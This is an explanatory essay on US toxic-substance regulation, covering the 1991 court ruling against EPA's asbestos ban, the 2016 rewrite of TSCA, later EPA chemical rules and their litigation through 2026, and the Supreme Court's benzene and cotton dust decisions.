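TSCA required EPA to protect "adequately" against an unreasonable risk "using the least burdensome requirements." It listed seven kinds of measure, including bans, limits on quantity, warning labels and record-keeping. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the Fifth Circuit's opinion, held that EPA must start with the least burdensome option, work out its costs and benefits, and move to a more burdensome one only if the first was inadequate. EPA had compared only two situations, no further regulation and a ban. It considered five versions of the ban, but these differed only in their dates.

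EPA had given reasons for rejecting milder measures. Many gaskets are too small to label, and a label inside an engine would not last. Respirators often fit badly, so workers take them off. EPA said that even under OSHA's exposure limit, thousands of workers faced a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000, and that workplace rules do not protect people who repair their own brakes. The court called this an "offhand rejection," which was unfair, since EPA had explained its reasons over several pages. But EPA had not estimated how many deaths any of these measures would prevent, and it had refused to compare conditions under the ban with those in a workplace that used the best available controls.

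That comparison could have changed the result. The challengers argued that stricter controls could reduce workplace exposure from brakes by as much as 90 percent. If controls had prevented 90 percent of the 122 cancers that EPA attributed to replacement brakes, a ban would have prevented only about 12 more. The court acknowledged that EPA may have been right that controls would do much less, but EPA had no figures to show this.

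The statute required EPA to choose the least burdensome measure, but the step-by-step procedure was the court's own reading of the statute. Smith said it was "plain" that Congress had listed the seven measures from most to least burdensome, but the last includes making a manufacturer replace or buy back its product, which could easily cost more than the warning labels listed third. The statute also did not require EPA to calculate costs and benefits for each measure, and the court accepted that Congress had not demanded "an exhaustive, full-scale cost-benefit analysis."

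Smith's procedure also depends on knowing how much risk is acceptable, because an agency can't call a milder measure inadequate without some idea of what would be adequate. EPA never specified an acceptable level. It believed that any exposure to asbestos carried some risk, and the court replied that Congress had not asked the agency to reduce risk to zero.

### Brakes, pipes and their substitutes

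Brakes and other friction products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that EPA expected the ban to prevent. Smith thought this was the agency's most impressive work, and he was "tempted to uphold" this part of the ban. He did not, because EPA had not established whether cars would still stop safely without asbestos brakes.

A study EPA commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers found that substitutes for many friction products would not be available soon, especially for replacement brakes, and might not be safe. One of its authors testified that deaths from skidding would probably outweigh any gain in health. EPA answered that the federal highway safety agency would soon regulate the new brakes. The court pointed out that a future regulation would not help if asbestos-free brakes worked badly in cars designed for asbestos ones. Most new cars already had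 asbestos-free disc brakes, and the court said it might have upheld the ban for them if EPA had dealt properly with the milder options.

Water utilities would have replaced asbestos-cement pipe mostly with plastic (PVC) or iron pipe. EPA conceded that making either might cause about as much cancer as making asbestos pipe, but it did not estimate the risk. Smith cited another EPA proceeding, in which the agency had estimated that PVC plants caused up to 20 deaths a year. The asbestos pipe ban would have prevented less than one death a year. The comparison exaggerates the problem because it counts the plants' whole output rather than the extra pipe that the ban would require, but EPA had given the court no better figure.

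TSCA required EPA to consider the availability of substitutes and the rule's effect on public health. It did not expressly require the agency to compare the toxicity of substitutes, but a ban that replaces one carcinogen with another may not protect anyone. The court did not require EPA to test every substitute, but the agency did have to respond when someone presented credible evidence that one was dangerous.

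Rothschild thinks the judges believed the industry too readily. EPA had found too little evidence that the substitute fibers caused cancer, and European cars already used asbestos-free brakes. Charles Elkins, who had run EPA's toxics office, later recalled that the analysis of substitutes was in the record and that his staff "didn't write the Federal Register notice well." This is a reasonable defense of EPA's work on fibers but a poor one of its work on pipe, where the agency had conceded the risk. OMB had also warned EPA by early 1985 that car accidents might increase.

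### Estimates that arrived too late

For many jobs EPA had no measurements of asbestos in the air, so it used figures from similar work. For example, it used exposures during pipe installation to estimate exposures during repair and disposal. These "analogous exposure" estimates raised the number of cancers EPA expected the ban to prevent from 164 to 202. For gaskets, they raised the number from about 7 to 32, after discounting.

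EPA adopted the method only after the hearings had ended, so the challengers could not question anyone about it. They had reason to, because EPA now estimated that more than 50,000 people worked with the gaskets, whereas its 1984 estimate for installing and removing them was 768. The Fifth Circuit relied on its earlier pool slide decision, in which an economic study had also appeared too late for comment.

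Smith somewhat overstated the effect of the late estimates. He wrote that they had raised the discounted total by more than a third, from 120 to 168, but the higher figure in EPA's rule is 148, an increase of about 23 percent. Correcting his figure does not fix the problem with the gasket estimate, most of which depended on the new method. EPA caused that problem and could have avoided it by publishing the method and inviting comments.

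### Discounting and the year 2000

Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the further away they are. At 3 percent a year, preventing one cancer 25 years from now counts as preventing about half a cancer today. EPA discounted the rule's costs at 3 percent and presented the benefits both with and without discounting. The court accepted the rate but held that EPA should discount benefits as well as costs, even when the benefits are lives saved.

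The court also objected to the date from which EPA discounted. The agency counted a cancer as prevented in the year when a worker avoided the exposure, because that is when the risk falls. Smith thought EPA should use the year when the illness would have appeared, often decades later, which makes the discounted benefit much smaller. Economists and ethicists still argue about discounting lives, and TSCA's list of factors does not mention it, so this part of the opinion rests on the court's view of good method.

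EPA's choice of time period was harder to defend. It counted only cancers from exposures over 13 years, ending in 2000, and treated the benefits of preventing later exposures as "unquantified." The ban on asbestos pipe would not begin until August 1996, so the analysis covered little more than four years of it. When challengers attacked the cost of the pipe ban, EPA replied that lives saved after 2000 would justify the cost. Smith wrote that unquantified benefits may "tip the balance in close cases" but are not a "trump card." In his view, an agency should not leave out benefits it could have estimated and then rely on them to justify a high cost.

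### What the pipe ban would have cost per life

The court's best-known calculation concerns asbestos-cement pipe. EPA expected the ban to cost between $128 million and $227 million, depending on the price of substitutes, and the court took it to save three lives:

$128 million ÷ 3 ≈ $43 million per life

$227 million ÷ 3 ≈ $76 million per life

Smith said he was using the figures most favorable to EPA, including undiscounted benefits. But EPA's undiscounted estimate for pipe was 4.30 cancers avoided, not three, which puts the cost at $30 million to $53 million for each one. The table shows how this cost changes with the method. In the last row, illness occurs 25 years after exposure.

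| How to count the cancers | Cancers prevented | Cost per cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 4.30 | $30–53 million |
| No discounting, without the late exposure estimates | 3.11 | $41–73 million |
| 3 percent, from the year of exposure (EPA's method) | 3.17 | $40–72 million |
| 3 percent, from the year of illness (the court's method) | about 1.5 | $85–150 million |

A higher discount rate would have made the ban look far worse. If the costs and the avoided exposures fall in roughly the same years, discounting shrinks both by similar amounts, so the rate matters mainly for the 25 years between exposure and illness. At 3 percent, that delay roughly doubles the cost per cancer avoided. At the 10 percent OMB wanted, it multiplies the cost by almost 11, to more than $400 million even at the low end.

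A longer time period would have helped EPA less than the agency suggested. If water utilities pay more for substitute pipe every year, costs and lives saved grow together, and the cost per life saved hardly changes. If all the costs came before 2000 and later years doubled the number of lives saved, the low undiscounted estimate of the cost per life saved would fall from $30 million to $15 million, still above the range of $400,000 to $7 million per life in EPA's guidelines at the time.

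The assumed potency of asbestos mattered more. EPA used average estimates from studies of people. It noted that upper-bound estimates, which it normally used when it had only animal data, could have raised its estimates of lung cancer deaths tenfold and mesothelioma deaths twentyfold. Even a tenfold increase would have lowered the cost of the pipe ban to between $3 million and $5 million per cancer avoided. Environmental groups urged the court to consider this, but it refused to rely on estimates that the agency had chosen not to use.

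Banning asbestos brakes would have cost much less per cancer prevented. EPA estimated the whole rule's cost at $459 million, and subtracting the bans on gaskets, pipe, shingles and coatings leaves about $53 million for everything else. The ban on brakes and other friction products would account for more than 100 of the cancers prevented, even after discounting, so it would cost at most about $500,000 per cancer prevented. The cost of saving a life therefore can't explain why the court rejected this ban, the most valuable part of the rule.

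TSCA required EPA to consider economic consequences but set no limit on the cost per life saved, and the court said it was not setting one either. It objected that EPA had defended spending $23.7 million on a shingle ban that would save a third of a life. In a footnote, Judge Smith added that swallowed toothpicks would probably kill more than twice as many people over 13 years as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

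### Defenders and critics

The ruling left some of EPA's work intact. The Fifth Circuit agreed that the agency could use TSCA against a danger that spanned many industries, and that it could treat all types of asbestos fiber as similarly harmful. EPA could also keep its ban on new uses and on products that were no longer sold in the United States when it issued the rule.

According to Rothschild, the decision's defenders include the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court. Breyer used the ban as an example of great regulatory effort that saves very few lives at high cost. That description fits the ban on asbestos pipe and shingles well, but not the ban on asbestos brakes. A better defense of the decision is that EPA had spent ten years on the rule and still could not tell the court what a less drastic rule would do.

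Critics say the court asked for more analysis than any agency could supply. Smith wrote that the ban could not stand "if there is any other regulation" that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The lawyer Granta Nakayama warned in 1992 that a challenger could always propose a slightly narrower rule and claim it would work about as well. EPA officials later told Congress's auditors that the agency would need a cost-benefit analysis for each use of a chemical, and that some chemicals have a hundred or more uses.

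Rothschild takes a position between the two. She agrees that EPA should have examined some intermediate restrictions, but considers the sentence about "any other regulation" absurd, since agencies normally compare three or four options. E. Donald Elliott, EPA's general counsel at the time, also said the opinion, if read literally, imposed an impossible burden, but he thought the judges wanted only "some evidence" that the agency had considered less drastic means and had a rational basis for rejecting them. Elliott's reading fits the case better, because EPA had not quantified any alternative. Still, an official planning the next ban could not be sure that another panel would read the opinion so generously.

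### Why EPA stopped banning chemicals

EPA asked the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case, but the court refused. The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court. In 1992 an EPA official told Congress that the asbestos ban was "not a dead issue," but the agency never reissued it under the original act. It also did not try to ban any other chemical already on the market before Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

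Rothschild argues that EPA could have justified the asbestos ban if it had counted more of the deaths and put a dollar value on them. She disputes the usual explanation, that the court had made bans impossible. She starts with EPA's estimate that its 1984 drafts would prevent 2,279 deaths among workers. Adding other diseases and deaths in the general population brings her total to about 4,400. At $3.7 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits come to $7.5 billion, compared with costs of $5.8 billion.

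Rothschild's calculation depends heavily on the general population. EPA had estimated that city dwellers faced a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 100,000 from asbestos in the air. Rothschild applies this risk to 175 million people, which gives 1,750 deaths, and assumes the ban would have prevented them all. Some of that asbestos would have come from buildings and products already in use, which a ban on new products could not remove. Unless EPA also counted more deaths, her own figures for the final rule show benefits of about $330 million and costs of about $450 million.

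Even if the ban's total benefits had exceeded its total costs, some parts would still have failed because the court examined it product by product. At $3.7 million per life, the pipe ban needed to prevent about 35 deaths to cover its lowest estimated cost, but EPA estimated it would prevent about four. Assigning a dollar value to those lives would also not have resolved the objections about missing alternatives, substitutes and late exposure estimates.

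Rothschild is more convincing when she argues that EPA could have tried again. The court had all but told the agency how to ban asbestos brakes in new cars, and a study of brake safety might have supported a ban on replacement brakes too. Several officials wanted to try again. Elliott suggested reissuing the rule, and Elkins thought doing so would not take much more analysis.

In interviews about 20 years later, former officials gave several reasons why EPA didn't start over on the rule. Staff who had worked on it for years were demoralized, and senior appointees showed little interest in trying again. Linda Fisher, who headed the toxics office, recalled a feeling that "people were getting out of asbestos faster than EPA could write a rule." The agency could also use another section of TSCA to stop companies from bringing back products they had abandoned. It turned to voluntary agreements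 with manufacturers instead.

Even given these reasons, the court's decision was probably a major cause of the retreat, though it did not make every new ban legally impossible. The staff were demoralized because they had lost the case, so their low morale was one way the decision had its effect. The shrinking market explains why EPA might leave asbestos alone, but not why it banned nothing else for 25 years, under presidents of both parties.

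EPA's leaders also had reasons to describe the ruling differently to different people. In March 1994 Lynn Goldman, who then ran the toxics program, told the asbestos industry's trade association that the decision did not cast doubt on the scientific case for a phase-out, and suggested that EPA could still issue a new rule. The association might take voluntary agreements more seriously if it feared another ban. At Senate hearings that year, she testified that the agency could not meet the least burdensome requirement as the court had interpreted it. Congress was more likely to change the law if it believed that EPA could not act under the existing one.

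Congress accepted the second account in 2016, when it removed the words "least burdensome" from the act and barred EPA from considering costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. EPA issued its next asbestos ban under the amended law in 2024, 35 years after the first.

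## Did the 2016 rewrite of the chemicals law fix the problem?

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which President Obama signed in June 2016, did get EPA to restrict existing chemicals again. By January 2025 the agency had issued six final rules under its main power to act against unreasonable risks, but few of them are secure. As of December 2026, one court had upheld one rule on the merits, and another court had struck down a second. A third, the new asbestos ban, survived because its challengers failed to prove they were entitled to sue. EPA has set out to revise the other three.

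### What Congress changed

The 2016 act separates judging risk from weighing costs, which the original TSCA combined. EPA first evaluates a chemical and decides whether it presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors." If it does, EPA must issue a rule, and considers costs only when choosing among restrictions.

In the terms of the Hand formula, Congress removed B, the burden of precautions, from the first step. EPA must now decide whether the expected harm is too large in itself, and Congress didn't say how large that is. This makes "unreasonable" even vaguer than before, because the word had implied a comparison between harm and cost. EPA has filled much of the gap with numerical benchmarks from its other programs.

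Congress also dropped the least burdensome requirement and raised the goal beyond adequate protection. If a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, EPA must now regulate it "to the extent necessary" so that it "no longer presents such risk," as the Second Circuit explained in *Labor Council v. EPA* (2021). EPA must take particular account of groups such as infants, pregnant women and workers, so a danger that is small for the average person can still be unreasonable for people who are more exposed or more easily harmed.

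Several of the changes respond to the 1991 asbestos decision. EPA must consider the cost-effectiveness of its rule and of at least one main alternative, which is much less work than estimating the effects of all seven measures in the statute. Before the agency bans a use, it must consider whether feasible, safer substitutes will be available. It may also exempt a critical use for a limited time if no safer substitute exists.

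The act sets deadlines too. EPA once chose whether to evaluate a chemical, but it must now keep a minimum number of evaluations under way. It has three years to finish each one, or three and a half with an extension. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose a rule within one year and complete it within two, though it can extend these deadlines by up to two years in total.

Congress left substantial evidence review in place and added a duty to use the "best available science," which gave challengers another argument.

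### The retail ban on methylene chloride

Methylene chloride is a solvent that strips paint quickly and gives off a vapor that can kill within hours. EPA began investigating it in 1985 but did little until 2012, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported 13 deaths among professional bathtub refinishers. In 2014 EPA published an assessment with evidence of 49 deaths since 1976.

In January 2017, days before President Obama left office, EPA proposed to ban the solvent in paint removers for consumers and for most commercial users. The Trump administration's final rule, issued in March 2019, protected only consumers, by banning sales to and by retailers. EPA put off a decision on commercial users and asked for comments on a training and certification program.

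The solvent industry's trade association and environmental groups both sued. The trade association argued that small businesses also buy from retailers and that EPA had not properly considered the costs. The environmental groups wanted the ban to cover commercial work. Wendy Hartley, whose son Kevin died in 2017 while refinishing a bathtub at work, joined the environmental groups in the case.

The Second Circuit rejected the industry's challenge and held that the other challenge was premature, because EPA was still considering what to do about commercial use. EPA had prepared this rule better than its 1989 asbestos ban. It had explained that a label would need to include more information than most users could absorb, and that some workers cannot wear respirators. It had also compared the retail ban with the main alternative, a ban on containers smaller than 55 gallons, and found that the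 retail ban would reduce the risk at a lower cost.

This was an easy case, though, because people killed by the solvent often die in the room where they were using it. Investigators can therefore usually link a death to the product, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission could with lawn mowers. EPA had also issued the rule under a special provision for chemicals it had assessed before June 2016, so the ruling did not test the new system of risk evaluations.

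### The wider rule and its defeat

EPA completed its first full evaluation of methylene chloride in June 2020. The evaluation covered 53 "conditions of use," the act's term for the actual or expected ways people make, process, sell, use or dispose of a chemical. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the agency found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them and none in the other six.

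In 2022 the Biden administration replaced the separate findings with a single finding for the whole chemical. It also stopped assuming that workers wear protective equipment and concluded that 52 of the 53 uses contributed to the risk. The rule that followed in May 2024 banned 40 uses and allowed 13 under strict limits on workers' exposure.

| Limit on methylene chloride in workplace air | EPA, 2024 | OSHA |
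|---|---|---|
| Average over eight hours | 2 parts per million | 25 parts per million |
| Average over 15 minutes | 16 parts per million | 125 parts per million |

Manufacturers and trade groups challenged the rule as too strict, while the Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged it as too weak. EPA filed its main brief in December 2024, a month before the administration changed. The following May, the agency told the Fifth Circuit that it would no longer defend its whole-chemical finding or its treatment of protective equipment, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). At oral argument in June 2025, EPA still defended most of the rule, which one judge called "a very, very, very stringent regulation," according to Borst's *Judges grill Trump admin over ‘blurry’ defense of toxics rule* (2025).

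On September 15, 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the court vacated the rule and the risk finding behind it, and denied the Sierra Club's petition. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) describes the main reasons. The court held that EPA must judge each condition of use separately. It found no substantial evidence for EPA's assumption that workers go without protective equipment, and found that this assumption conflicted with OSHA's standards and EPA's past practice. It also held that EPA had not justified setting limits so far below OSHA's.

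The Fifth Circuit treated the phrase "to the extent necessary" as a limit on what EPA may do. The Second Circuit had emphasized the other half of the sentence, which requires EPA to make sure the chemical no longer presents the risk. The two readings are compatible, since a rule can do too little or too much. But the Fifth Circuit's reading could bring back much of the least burdensome requirement. If ventilation and respirators would remove the unreasonable part of a risk, a ban goes further than necessary. To defend a ban, EPA would have to estimate how much risk the milder measures would leave, a figure it lacked for asbestos brakes in 1989, and explain why that risk was still unreasonable.

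The court's objection about protective equipment has some merit. When EPA changed its policy in 2022, it said only that it would not assume that all workers always wear the equipment properly, as the legal news site JD Supra reported in the case of a flame retardant. Few people would dispute that, but calculating the risk as if nobody wears any equipment is a much stronger assumption, and it is probably wrong for many factories.

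EPA had a reason not to assume that workers wear protective equipment, however. If it assumes that workers are protected and therefore finds no unreasonable risk, it has no basis for requiring the protection. A health research program at the University of California, San Francisco also argued in comments to the agency that many workers lack adequate equipment and training (UCSF PRHE 2025). Ideally, EPA would use data on how often workers in each industry wear the equipment and how well it works, but it often has none.

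The *East Fork* court also put more weight on the standard of review than some other courts do. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reads the ruling as confirming that substantial evidence review under TSCA is more rigorous than ordinary review of agency decisions, and that EPA needs a robust justification for discounting information in the record. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had recently been more equivocal. In *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (Gould, 2026), it called review under TSCA "more probing" but added that in practice courts apply the two tests to an agency's factual conclusions in much the same way.

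### One chemical or many uses?

Suppose a solvent is dangerous when mechanics spray it in a garage but harmless inside a sealed reactor. If EPA judges each use separately, it finds that only the spraying presents an unreasonable risk and regulates only that use. If it judges the chemical as a whole, it finds that the solvent presents an unreasonable risk and then decides which uses to restrict.

Whether EPA makes one risk finding for a whole chemical or a separate finding for each use matters to people who are exposed in more than one way. A worker might breathe a little of a chemical on the job and a little more at home, and separate findings could miss the total. The choice also affects states, because a finding that a use poses no unreasonable risk generally prevents them from adding new restrictions on that use. Companies don't want EPA to declare a chemical dangerous when many of its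 uses are safe.

The statute supports both sides to some extent. It directs EPA to decide whether "a chemical substance" presents an unreasonable risk, which suggests a single decision for each chemical, but "under the conditions of use," which suggests considering each condition separately. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2024) argued that the steps for evaluating and regulating a chemical make sense only if EPA decides use by use. A group of states argued, in a brief posted by the California Attorney General (2026), that EPA was right to regulate the risk of another solvent, trichloroethylene, as a whole.

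EPA has changed its position several times. Its 2017 procedural rule favored separate findings. Health and environmental groups challenged that approach in the Ninth Circuit, but in 2019 the court declined to decide the question because it was not yet clear how EPA would apply the rule. The groups did win a related ruling that EPA could not ignore "legacy uses," such as asbestos insulation that is no longer made but is still in buildings. The Environmental Defense Fund (2019), an advocacy group, also welcomed the court's conclusion that the rule gave EPA no discretion to leave conditions of use out of an evaluation.

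EPA made separate findings for each use of a chemical in its first ten evaluations. It switched to whole-chemical findings in 2022 and made them mandatory in a procedural rule in May 2024. In September 2025 it proposed to switch back. *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the proposal would also change how the agency accounts for protective equipment and other workplace controls.

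The current EPA has begun to work the same way. According to the National Law Review, its planned rule for 1,2-dichloroethane, an industrial chemical, will focus on the 15 uses that drive the risk to workers.

The disputed whole-chemical finding made little difference for methylene chloride. EPA had already found unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses when it judged each use separately, and it added five more mainly because it stopped assuming that workers wore protective equipment. The whole-chemical approach would matter more for a chemical with one dangerous use and dozens of harmless ones, though EPA would still struggle to show that restricting a harmless use was "necessary."

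### The second asbestos ban

EPA's 2024 asbestos rule is much narrower than the one it issued in 1989. It covers chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported, and bans its remaining uses in brakes, gaskets and the diaphragms some plants use to make chlorine. Some chlorine producers have up to 12 years to convert their plants.

The rule shows how much the new treatment of costs could matter. Few workers still handled chrysotile, so EPA valued the benefits it could quantify at only thousands of dollars a year, compared with costs in the tens of millions. Judge Smith probably would not have accepted a ban on those figures in 1991. Under the amended act, EPA could find the risk unreasonable without considering them, although it still had to consider them when it chose a ban.

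The challenges again came from both sides. Chemical industry associations said the ban went too far. The United Steelworkers objected that EPA had given interim protection to workers who make titanium dioxide but not to others who handle the same kind of gasket. Public health groups and firefighters' unions wanted EPA to ban other types and uses of asbestos.

*No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the new administration considered rewriting the rule but gave up the idea in July 2025. In May 2026 the industry petitioners dropped their claim that EPA had overestimated the risk by relying on worst-case assumptions (American Chemistry Council, *Industry Petitioners’ Notice of Withdrawal of Issue*, 2026). Olin, a chlorine producer that had sued in its own name, withdrew the same month.

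On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* for lack of standing, the right to bring a case in federal court (Engelhardt, 2026). To have standing, a challenger must show an actual or imminent injury that the agency caused and a court could remedy. EPA had not raised the issue. The judges raised it themselves a few days before oral argument, then refused to consider the evidence that the parties submitted afterward.

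The industry associations had devoted only a sentence or so to standing and had not shown which companies belonged to them. The Steelworkers had not named a single affected member. The firefighters had filed evidence on time, including data showing that firefighters develop mesothelioma at twice the rate of the general population. The court still considered their claim of increased risk too speculative.

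Some of these failures are easier to fix than others. A trade association can usually succeed next time by filing a statement from a member that has to comply with the rule, but people who want a stricter rule may be able to show only a somewhat higher chance of falling ill decades later.

The ban stands, but no court has decided whether EPA justified it. Engelhardt expressly declined to discuss what *East Fork* means for other rules. The losing parties could still seek a rehearing or ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The ordinary 60-day period for challenging the rule ended long ago, so if the decision holds, the most likely threat to the ban is EPA itself.

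### Rules that did too little

The Ninth Circuit's 2026 decision concerned decaBDE, a toxic, long-lasting flame retardant that is used in electronics and vehicle parts and builds up in the food chain. In 2016 Congress ordered EPA to act quickly on a few chemicals of this kind. EPA had to reduce exposure to them "to the extent practicable" and did not need to evaluate their risks first.

EPA banned the manufacture and sale of decaBDE, with delays for some industries, but did little about recycled plastic, waste or sewage sludge that contains it. Judge Gould rejected EPA's argument that exposure from recycled products was low, because Congress had already decided that chemicals such as decaBDE needed regulation. EPA also had weak evidence for its claim that testing would be too expensive. One of its two studies did not isolate the cost of testing for decaBDE, and the other concerned lead and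 phthalates in children's products.

EPA had also considered only a complete ban on recycling these plastics, not narrower restrictions on sources such as scrapped cars and electronic waste. This resembles the mistake that led a court to strike down most of the 1989 asbestos rule, except that EPA now used the cost of a total ban as a reason to not restrict recycling at all. The court left the existing rule in force while EPA reconsiders it.

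Citizens can also petition EPA to regulate a chemical and go to court if it refuses. In 2024 a federal trial judge found that fluoride in drinking water posed an unreasonable risk and ordered EPA to act. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* reports that the appeals court threw out the order in May 2026 without deciding whether the risk was unreasonable.

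### The count so far

The table lists the six rules that EPA issued under its ordinary authority between June 2016 and January 2025.

| Rule | Issued | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methylene chloride in consumer paint removers | March 2019 | Upheld in 2021 |
| Chrysotile asbestos | March 2024 | In force; challenges dismissed without a ruling on the merits |
| Methylene chloride, most uses | May 2024 | Struck down |
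| Trichloroethylene | December 2024 | Partly delayed; EPA plans to revise it |
| Perchloroethylene | December 2024 | EPA plans to revise it |
| Carbon tetrachloride | December 2024 | EPA apparently plans to revise it |

In January 2021, EPA issued five more rules, including the one on decaBDE, under the special provision for long-lasting toxic chemicals. It has since amended two of them, and a court has sent one of those two back to the agency.

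The last three rules in the table came out within about a month of President Trump's return to office. Bloomberg Law's *Unions Drop Lawsuit Over Solvent Rule to Focus on EPA's Revision* (2026) reported in March that EPA was revising three Biden-era chemical rules being challenged in court. It named the trichloroethylene rule as one of them, and the carbon tetrachloride rule is probably another.

EPA has repeatedly postponed some requirements for the trichloroethylene uses that the rule temporarily exempted. It also told the Fifth Circuit that it expected to propose changes to its rule on perchloroethylene, a solvent and degreaser, in the summer of 2026 and finish in 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Plans to Issue Revised Perchloroethylene Rule by Summer* (2026). Neither the industry nor the environmental groups in that case opposed pausing it longer. One provision EPA is reconsidering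 is the workplace limit of 0.14 parts per million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025).

EPA's authority to charge chemical companies fees under TSCA was due to expire at the end of September 2026, which gave Congress a reason to reopen the law. In January, House Republicans circulated a draft bill that changed more than the fees. Congress could end the whole-chemical dispute by specifying in one sentence which kind of finding it wants. Defining "unreasonable risk" would be much harder, because members would have to agree on how much danger is acceptable.

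### Courts or elections?

Changes of administration now seem to threaten more rules than courts do. Courts have struck down one of the six rules, while the second Trump administration has moved to revise three and briefly considered rewriting a fourth. The statutory timetable makes this risk hard to avoid. An evaluation and a rule take five years if EPA meets every deadline without an extension, and up to seven and a half with extensions, so EPA might not finish both within one presidential term. EPA evaluated methylene chloride under Trump, changed the finding and wrote the rule under Biden, and defended only part of its work after Trump returned.

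A new administration can delay a rule more easily than it can repeal one. It can ask a court to pause a case and postpone some of the deadlines, but to weaken the rule permanently it must complete a new rulemaking and support the change with evidence. The decaBDE decision shows that judges will examine an agency's reasons for doing less. EPA may also have retreated quickly on asbestos because allowing more of it would have been hard to justify.

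The courts are still a serious obstacle. EPA's change of position probably did not decide *East Fork*, because judges must now interpret statutes for themselves and the court also found fault with the agency's evidence. The court's demand that EPA justify restrictions use by use may outlast the current administration. If a future EPA returned to whole-chemical findings, it would face that precedent in any challenge heard by the Fifth Circuit. The trichloroethylene case is before the Third Circuit in Philadelphia, which is free to disagree with the Fifth.

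## How did agencies put numbers on a standard that had none?

When Congress removed costs from EPA's risk findings in 2016, the agency already had numerical benchmarks. Federal regulators had been developing them since the 1980s, partly because of a Supreme Court decision about benzene in workplaces. That case involved OSHA, whose statute does not use the phrase "unreasonable risk" for toxic substances, but the decision gave regulators a number they could use, a one-in-a-thousand chance of death.

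### The benzene decision

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA, when it limits a toxic substance, to choose the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible," that no worker suffers material harm, even after a working lifetime of exposure. For carcinogens, OSHA presumed that no exposure was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, a component of gasoline that causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1.

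OSHA had strong evidence that benzene caused leukemia at high doses but very little at 10 parts per million. Justice Stevens (1980) reviewed the evidence in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. Dow Chemical had found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2, and the three had apparently never been exposed to more than 9 parts per million. But they had probably handled other carcinogens, and none of the workers with much higher exposures had died of leukemia, so Dow's researchers did not regard the deaths as proof. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. OSHA refused to rely on that estimate and offered none of its own, saying only that the benefits were "likely to be appreciable." It calculated that employers would have to spend about $266 million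 on equipment and nearly $200 million more in the first year.

The Court struck down the limit by five votes to four, but no opinion had a majority. Justice Stevens wrote the main one, which three other justices joined at least in part. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case, Justice Powell would also have required costs to bear a reasonable relationship to benefits. Justice Rehnquist thought Congress had unconstitutionally left a basic legislative choice to OSHA.

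Stevens started from the act's definition of a standard, which requires it to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe workplaces. He wrote that "safe" does not mean risk-free, since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. Before setting any limit, OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that a change in practices could reduce it. OSHA also had the burden of proving that a significant risk was more likely than not. Without these requirements, it could impose huge costs for almost no benefit, because industry used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens. Stevens added that Congress might not be able to delegate such sweeping power.

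Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. But if the odds were one in a thousand that regularly inhaling gasoline vapor would be fatal, a reasonable person "might well consider the risk significant." He said the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket." OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

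The gasoline risk is a million times the water risk, but the water figure is for a single drink and the gasoline figure is for repeated exposure. Someone who drank five glasses a day for 70 years would drink about 128,000 glasses. At one in a billion per glass, the lifetime risk would be about 1 in 8,000. With repeated exposure in both cases, the "clearly" insignificant risk is about one-eighth of the one that might be significant.

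The industry's estimate for benzene fell between the two examples. Two deaths every six years would add up to 15 over a 45-year career, or a risk of about 1 in 2,000 for each of the 30,000 workers. OSHA could have argued that this risk was significant. Stevens took no position on what the evidence might support, but he faulted OSHA for not making the required finding. In 1987 the agency issued the same limit again, this time estimating that the risk at the old limit was well above one in a thousand.

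### What follows once a risk is significant

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject a year later in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), usually called the Cotton Dust case. Workers who breathe cotton dust can develop byssinosis, or brown lung, and at least 35,000 current and retired mill workers had its most disabling form. OSHA limited the dust in yarn manufacturing to 200 micrograms per cubic meter and expected the whole standard to cost industry $656.5 million.

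For cotton dust, OSHA had the kind of data it had lacked for benzene. A study had measured how common byssinosis, a lung disease, was among workers at different dust levels. About 25 percent had at least a mild form at 500 micrograms per cubic meter, the limit that industry proposed, compared with about 13 percent at 200. The Supreme Court found it "difficult to imagine what else the agency could do" to satisfy the benzene decision.

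The textile companies argued that OSHA also had to show that the benefits were reasonable relative to the costs. Justice Brennan, writing for a majority of five, disagreed. He reasoned that "feasible" means capable of being done, and that by using the word Congress had already placed workers' health above everything except what industry could achieve. OSHA therefore did not need a cost-benefit analysis for toxic substances. By the same logic, it could reject the union's request for a 100-microgram limit because the industry lacked the technology to meet it.

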